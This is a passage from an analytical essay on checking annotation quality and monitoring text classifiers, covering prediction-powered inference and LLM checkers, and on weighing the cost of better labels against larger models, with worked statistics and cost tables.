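A builder can check annotators with hidden texts, which experts have already labelled and which are mixed into the annotators' normal work. Only 9% of the papers in Klie and colleagues' collection mentioned such control questions. A few hidden texts are not enough to judge annotators fairly. If a builder hid 20 texts and dismissed annotators who got fewer than 17 right, this would dismiss 13% of annotators who are right 90% of the time and keep 41% of those who are right only 80% of the time. Easy texts mostly reveal carelessness, so the set should include some that test difficult rules. The builder must also update the expert labels whenever the codebook changes.

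Having two people label the same sample of texts shows whether agreement is falling. Klie and colleagues estimate that measuring an agreement coefficient of about 0.8 to within 0.05 takes around 500 texts. A team that double-labels 50 texts a week would need ten weeks to collect that many, and could detect only large changes sooner.

If all annotators gradually start flagging milder posts, they may still agree with each other. Having them relabel old texts can detect the shift, because the original labels provide a fixed comparison. The annotators should not know which texts are old, and enough time should have passed for them to forget their earlier answers.

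In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, 80 repeated phrases were too few to tell whether one annotator's labels had drifted or only varied by chance. Repeating mostly borderline texts should make drift easier to detect, since labels for clear cases rarely change.

Recording the codebook version with each label takes almost no effort and shows which labels were made under an old rule and may need rereading. Without version numbers, a builder may have to guess from dates, which is risky if some annotators kept using an old copy of the codebook.

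Monitoring the share of posts in each category requires no new labels. If a classifier normally flags 14% of 10,000 posts a day, chance alone would rarely move that share by more than 0.7 percentage points, so a jump to 16% is worth investigating. The cause could be a news event, a spam campaign or a software fault. But stable shares do not show that the labels are still right. For example, a classifier trained before Meta's rule change could have kept flagging the same share of posts, including some that the new rules allowed.

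### How small a decline is visible?

The most direct way to monitor accuracy is to have experts label a random sample of recent texts and compare their labels with the classifier's. Suppose the classifier is right on 360 of 400 texts, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval is

90% ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 90% ± 2.9 points

The true accuracy could therefore be from about 87% to 93%. If it fell from 90% to 88%, comparing two such samples would detect the decline only about 15% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the builder would need about 3,800 texts in each sample.

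The uncertainty is much greater for a rare category. If 15% of the 400 texts are hateful, only 60 are available to measure recall. A recall of 63% would have an interval of about 12 points either way.

Combining three monthly samples narrows the interval for accuracy to 1.7 points, but the builder learns about problems later. These calculations assume that the expert labels are correct and that any errors in them are independent. If one expert labels the whole sample and misunderstands a rule, the true uncertainty is greater than calculated.

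### How prediction-powered inference works

An LLM can label far more texts than experts can, but its mistakes may bias the result. Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of expert labels to estimate this bias and remove it. Halterman and Keith recommend it to social scientists who want to know, for example, what share of news articles report a protest. They adapted the procedure from work by Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023):

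corrected share = F − (f − y)

F is the share of all N texts that the LLM puts in the category. Experts label a random sample of n texts. In this sample, the LLM puts a share f in the category and the experts put a share y in it. The difference f − y is the estimated bias.

Suppose an LLM flags 13% of 100,000 posts as hateful. Experts label a random 500 of those posts and flag 80 (16%). The LLM flags 60 of the same 500 (12%), including 50 of the experts' 80. In this sample, the LLM underestimates the hateful share by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 posts is 13% + 4% = 17%.

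The 95% confidence interval is the corrected share plus or minus

1.96 × √(V/N + W/n)

V is the variance of the LLM's labels, counting "hateful" as 1 and "not hateful" as 0. It is 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.113. W is the variance of the difference between the LLM's label and the expert's. The LLM and the experts disagree on 40 of the 500 posts, so W is 40/500 − 0.04² = 0.078. The interval is 2.5 points either way.

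The expert labels alone would give 16% ± 3.2 points, and the experts would have to label about 850 posts to narrow the margin to ± 2.5 points. The LLM's labels alone would give 13% ± 0.2 points, but that estimate is probably wrong by several points despite its narrow margin.

A better LLM makes the corrected estimate more precise. If it disagreed with the experts on 2% of posts, the interval would shrink to about 1.3 points. If it disagreed on more than about 14%, this simple version would be less precise than the expert labels alone.

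The procedure can be cheap. Halterman and Keith imagine an analyst who spends a few weeks on the codebook, $10 on an LLM and one day labelling the sample. But the procedure corrects only the total, and each post keeps its LLM label. The sample must be random, and the analyst cannot also use it to fine-tune the LLM, because the LLM would then do better on the sample than on other texts. The correction also depends on the experts' labels being right, which is why it failed in Halterman and Keith's simulation of an incomplete codebook.

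### LLMs as checkers

An LLM can also check a classifier's output. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier Predictions* (Tsymbalov, 2025) describes this for a company whose classifier sorts Russian customer messages into about 250 categories. In one version, the LLM decides whether the predicted category fits. In another, it picks one of the classifier's five most likely categories or refuses to pick. If the LLM's probability for its answer is below a threshold, a person decides instead.

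To test these checkers, experts labelled 18,000 examples for the yes-or-no task and 12,000 for the choice among five options. The company's regular annotators and the LLM then labelled the same examples. Tsymbalov counts the LLM as better than the annotators only if it matches or beats them on every measure. This is fairer than demanding perfection, because it compares the LLM with the people it would replace. The LLMs did worse when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered with a single token, though this may not be true of newer models.

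Choosing from five options is quicker than choosing from 250, but the checker cannot choose the correct category if the classifier left it out. The threshold also catches only mistakes where the LLM's confidence is low, so a checker that makes the same mistake as the classifier with high confidence will approve it.

Few companies have 30,000 expert labels for such a test. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a statistical test for comparing an LLM judge with human annotators when each person has labelled only a few items. In simulations, it passed the worse model less than 5% of the time. It needs more items when there are only two possible labels or when each item has few labels.

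Even a good LLM checker can give a misleading estimate of a classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and an LLM judges both its right and its wrong answers correctly 90% of the time. The LLM will approve 82% of all answers (81% that are right and 1% that are wrong), so the classifier will appear to be 82% accurate. Half of the answers the LLM rejects will be right.

Prediction-powered inference can correct this estimate with the 400 expert labels from the earlier example. If the LLM checker is right 90% of the time, the interval would still be about three points either way, no narrower than with the expert labels alone. If it is right 98% of the time, the interval would shrink to about 1.4 points either way. Experts would have to label about 1,800 texts to get that precision without the LLM.

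## When is better labelling worth more than a larger model?

Better labels and a larger model often have to come out of the same budget. A researcher who wants to know which improves accuracy more for the same money has to vary both on the same task and score every combination on one reliable test set. Few have done this, and the best-known arguments for spending on data rely on other kinds of evidence.

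### The data-centric argument

In March 2021, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng gave an online talk urging developers to hold the model fixed and improve the data, an approach known as data-centric AI. He cited three industrial inspection projects. In one, a system for finding defects in steel stayed at 76.2% accuracy after work on the model but reached 93.1% after work on the data. Better data added 3.1 and 0.4 points in the other two. In a study by Sambasivan and colleagues at Google the same year, 92% of the 53 AI practitioners interviewed had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a neglected data problem causes damage much later in the project.

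Ng's examples and the interviews are both good reasons to take data seriously. But Ng chose his examples to illustrate his argument, and they involved images rather than text. The interviews did not compare better data with better models.

### A test with 135 conditions

A preprint from August 2026 tried to test the argument on text. The researcher used five collections and three classifiers: LinearSVC, a simple model based on word frequencies, and two encoders, DistilBERT and the larger RoBERTa. Confident learning flagged between 0% and 54.7% of the labels as probably wrong. The researcher then removed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the flagged texts, or gave them the method's suggested labels. Including the unchanged data, this produced nine versions of each collection and 135 conditions. The table gives macro F1, in per cent, before and after removing every flagged text.

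| Collection | Flagged | LinearSVC | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitext (customer requests) | 0.0% | 99.0 → 99.0 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| AG News (news topics) | 3.5% | 90.6 → 93.9 | 93.0 → 95.5 | 93.7 → 95.9 |
| CLINC150 (150 kinds of request) | 3.7% | 89.3 → 92.1 | 96.6 → 97.1 | 97.9 → 98.2 |
| Yelp (reviews with one to five stars) | 33.9% | 54.4 → 80.3 | 60.2 → 71.4 | 63.1 → 74.6 |
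| Kaggle (synthetic support tickets) | 54.7% | 20.2 → 20.5 | 17.1 → 14.8 | 7.0 → 8.8 |

Three of the four hypotheses held. The encoders beat LinearSVC on every version of the three collections with less than 10% noise. On Yelp, the only collection with between 20% and 40% noise, LinearSVC gained the most from removal and overtook both encoders once three quarters of the flagged reviews were removed. The encoders also did better on Yelp with removal than with relabelling. The preprint says relabelling made DistilBERT worse there, but in its results DistilBERT's score rises from 60.2 to 66.3. The fourth hypothesis, that no classifier would beat chance above 40% noise, narrowly failed because LinearSVC reached 28.1 on the relabelled Kaggle tickets, where chance is about 20.

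### How the cleaning made the test easier

LinearSVC, a simple model, gained 26 points on Yelp after the data was cleaned and beat two encoders, but this result may overstate the value of clean data. The researcher cleaned each collection before splitting it into training and test parts, so the flagged texts were removed from the test set too. Confident learning had used LinearSVC's own predictions to flag them, so the removed texts were mostly ones that LinearSVC got wrong.

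A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose LinearSVC learned nothing from the cleaning and made exactly the same predictions as before. If it had been wrong on every removed text, its new score would be the old one divided by the share of texts that remained. (This treats macro F1 as accuracy, which is reasonable here because the categories are about equally common.)

| Collection | Original score | Expected score with no learning | Actual score |
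|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.6 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| CLINC150 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Yelp | 54.4 | 82.3 | 80.3 |

The easier test could explain nearly all of LinearSVC's improvement. The encoders gained less, presumably because they had already classified some of the removed texts correctly. If RoBERTa's predictions on Yelp also stayed the same, they had matched the original star rating for about 41% of the removed reviews, so many of those ratings were probably not mistakes. Relabelling has a similar problem, because the new test labels came from LinearSVC's predictions.

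The researcher tested the error detection, but on images with artificial label errors. With 25% of the labels wrong, its F1 was 0.52 for symmetric errors and 0.43 for class-conditional ones; with 40% wrong, it was 0.61 and 0.48. An F1 of about 0.5 could mean that half of the flagged labels were correct and half of the wrong labels were missed. In the preprint, the researcher treats detection as unreliable below about 20% noise. Three of the five collections fall below that level.

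The cost comparison has a different flaw. It prices relabelling at $0.0003, $0.10, $0.40 or $2.00 per text, from a cheap LLM to a human expert, and keeps only the options that no other option beats on both cost and F1. On Yelp, the only such option was removal with LinearSVC, at $0.05. But no person relabelled any texts, so the higher prices include an expert's work while the measured effect comes from LinearSVC's predictions.

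The scores on the unchanged data are more useful, and they support using the better model. Replacing LinearSVC with RoBERTa raised macro F1 on CLINC150 by 8.6 points, for about a dollar of computing time. Manually checking the 837 flagged labels at $0.40 each would have cost $335, and probably could not have raised macro F1 as much. On the Kaggle tickets, where the labels seem to have almost nothing to do with the text, neither remedy helped much, and a better model didn't either.

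The preprint recommends simple models above roughly 30% noise, but that threshold is based on Yelp alone. RoBERTa, with about 125 million parameters, is also very small by 2026 standards, so the study provides little evidence about whether to buy a large model.

### Changing the labels and keeping the test

In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers, students, an LLM and an expert label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. They trained several models on each set of labels and scored them all on a fixed test set of 924 other sentences, which two experts had labelled. The simpler task was to name each aspect the reviewer judges in a sentence, such as food or service, and whether the judgement is positive or negative. The harder task also required marking the words that refer to the aspect. The table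 gives F1 for a small model and for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Task and model | Crowd labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler task, BERT | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| Simpler task, Llama | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Harder task, T5 | 51.3 | 64.0 |
| Harder task, Llama | 65.5 | 71.5 |

On the simpler task, the larger model helped much more than better labels did. Switching from BERT to Llama added 8.6 points with crowd labels, while expert labels added only 1.3 points to BERT. On the harder task, the two changes added similar amounts (14.2 points for Llama and 12.7 for expert labels), and together they added 20.2. Llama still gained 6 points from expert labels, so the larger model only partly made up for the lower quality of the crowd labels.

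The difference between the tasks makes sense because crowdworkers could pick a category about as well as anyone, but they often marked too many words or split a phrase in two. The expert followed the same updated guidelines as the people who made the test set, so part of the expert's advantage may come from sharing their conventions about where a phrase ends, but a company that wants those conventions would still benefit from the expert's labels.

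Getting better labels can itself involve a larger model, because a builder can use one once as an annotator and then run a small model. T5 scored 60.7 on the harder task when trained on labels from Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, well above its score with crowd labels. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that these labels cost at most $0.0025 per sentence, against £0.41 for three crowdworkers.

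A small model trained on a larger model's labels may learn the larger one's mistakes. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, studied this with medical images. When most labels came from one AI model, classifiers with 8 million to 89 million parameters all performed about equally well (an AUC of 0.841 to 0.865). Adding the AI model's labels to expert ones helped only while expert labels were scarce. The extra labels began to make the classifier worse at about 100 expert labels on one dataset, and somewhere between 20 and 500 on the other two. The researchers suggest adding them only if a classifier trained on the expert labels alone does worse than the AI annotator on a small expert-labelled sample. This rule predicted the direction of the effect in 39 of 42 cases. The results may differ for text, but the test is easy to repeat.

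Better labels may help a larger model more than a smaller one. Google Research (2025) described a way to replace large training sets with far fewer high-quality labels. According to Kocpc, a technology site, the company replaced about 100,000 labelled advertisements with fewer than 500 labelled by experts. The smaller of two models did about as well as before, while the larger one improved by 55% to 65%. Google also chose unusually informative advertisements for the experts to label, so the gain does not come from label quality alone.

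### Training labels against a larger model

Other studies compare a small model that has training labels with a large model that does not. In political science, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.831 for ConfliBERT, a fine-tuned encoder with 110 million parameters, and 0.665 for DeepSeek V3.2, which has about 685 billion. Only ConfliBERT had training labels, so the result shows the value of task-specific training. It does not show a drawback of size, although the paper describes the relationship between size and performance as negative.

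A wider comparison gives a more even result. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 LLMs, including several leading models of 2026, on 18 tasks without giving them any training examples. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large from 2023 beat the best of them on 9 of the 17 tasks with a published score. On implicit hate speech, RoBERTa scored 62.5 and the best LLM 59.7. On recognising persuasion strategies in single texts, the best LLM scored 72.4 and RoBERTa 52.0. The comparison slightly favours the LLMs, because the researchers picked the best one for each task after seeing the results. It may also favour RoBERTa, which could learn the annotators' habits along with the categories.

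A larger model can also reduce the number of labels needed. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026), a simple classifier for African-language news needed about 400 labels to reach 90% of its full performance. A large pretrained model had reached a similar level with ten labels per category. The paper describes this as a choice between "40 labels and a GPU or 400 labels and a laptop". At $0.40 per label, the 360 extra labels would cost $144, so the cheaper option depends mainly on whether the builder already has a GPU.

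### Auditing the errors first

An audit of a classifier's apparent errors can show its builder what is wrong with it, which results from other datasets cannot do. Suppose a classifier disagrees with the gold label on 120 of 1,000 randomly chosen texts, so its measured accuracy is 88%. Experts reread the 120 texts without knowing which label came from the classifier, and sort the disagreements by cause.

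| Cause | Texts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gold label is wrong | 40 | Correct the label |
| The codebook does not settle the case | 30 | Add a rule, then relabel |
| The gold label follows an old definition | 15 | Relabel the affected categories |
| The classifier is wrong | 35 | Better training data or a better model |

A perfect model could correct only the 35 real errors, or 3.5 points. If the classifier was right on the 55 texts with wrong or outdated gold labels, correcting those labels would raise its measured accuracy to 93.5%. This would not improve the classifier, but the training labels probably have similar problems, and correcting them might. The 30 unsettled texts have no correct answer until someone writes a rule, and some of them may then turn out to be model errors.

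The audit is still incomplete because it skipped the 880 texts on which the classifier and the gold label agree. A classifier that learned the annotators' mistakes or an outdated definition will agree with gold labels that are wrong for the same reason.

Suppose the experts also check 200 of the 880 texts and find that both labels are wrong on 10. That suggests about 44 such texts in all, though the true number could easily be anywhere from 20 to 70. The classifier then has around 79 real errors instead of 35, and a better model could raise accuracy by up to 7.9 points. But 4.4 points of that gain would count as new mistakes under the existing gold labels, so the builder would have to correct those labels before comparing models.

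*ACT as Human* (2025) found a similar gap when an AI model chose which labels people should review. Even when there were as many reviews as wrong labels, the model missed some errors, and classifiers trained on the result did slightly worse. In the same study, reviewing another 10% of the data nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets.

### One-off and recurring costs

Relabelling is mostly a one-off cost, while a larger model costs more for every text it classifies. The table shows a hypothetical company that classifies a million texts a month. The label prices are two of the four from the August preprint, and the running costs come from Valdes Gonzalez for the encoder and Ibrahim and Zaki for the LLMs. I assumed the working hours.

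| Item | How often | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Once | 320 texts, two experts, $2 per label | $1,280 |
| Codebook revision | When definitions change | 80 hours of expert work at $50 | $4,000 |
| Relabelling | After the audit or a revision | 10,000 texts at $0.40 | $4,000 |
| Retraining an encoder | After relabelling | Computing time | A few dollars |
| Monitoring | Every month | 400 expert labels at $2 | $800 |
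| Running an encoder | Every month | A million texts | $10 |
| Running Gemma 4 31B | Every month | A million texts | $55 |
| Running Gemini 3.8 Flash | Every month | A million texts | $856 |
| Running Claude Opus 5 | Every month | A million texts | $6,080 |

The company needs a sound codebook and monitoring whichever model it uses, so those costs should not count against better labels. It is choosing between spending $4,000 on relabelling and paying the extra cost of running an LLM. At these prices, $4,000 would run Opus 5 for about 20 days, Gemini for nearly five months, or Gemma for about six years. A research team classifying 50,000 texts once would pay only $43 for Gemini or $304 for Opus 5, and could hardly justify relabelling 10,000 texts to save that.

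A more expensive model does not always produce better labels. In Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median F1 of any LLM across the main tasks, although Opus 5 cost seven times as much.

Human labels can also cost more than they seem to. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and LLMs interpret the word "they", crowdworkers charged about $0.41 per label. But the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, which raised the price of a usable label to $0.93. Labels from carefully recruited students cost $0.69.

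A detailed codebook adds to the cost of every LLM request that includes it. Providers charge by the token, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 120 to 150 tokens per 100 words. A 2,000-word codebook therefore adds at least 2,400 tokens to each request. At $1 per million tokens, sending it with each of a million texts adds at least $2,400, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

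A company can reduce the bill by sending only some texts to the large model. Ibrahim and Zaki kept the high-confidence labels from a very cheap classifier and sent the remaining texts to Gemini. This cost 56% as much as using Gemini alone, and median accuracy was 67.4% rather than 67.8%. The saving depends on the cheap model having low confidence when it is wrong. On an empathy task, it had high confidence in its labels for 78% of the texts, but only 38% of those labels were correct.

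OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for content moderation. Smaller classifiers select texts for a large model, which applies a written policy to each one. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the open versions of this model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach when policies must change quickly or there are too few labelled examples to train a good classifier. In those cases, a company might reasonably pay more per text to avoid relabelling its training data after every revision.
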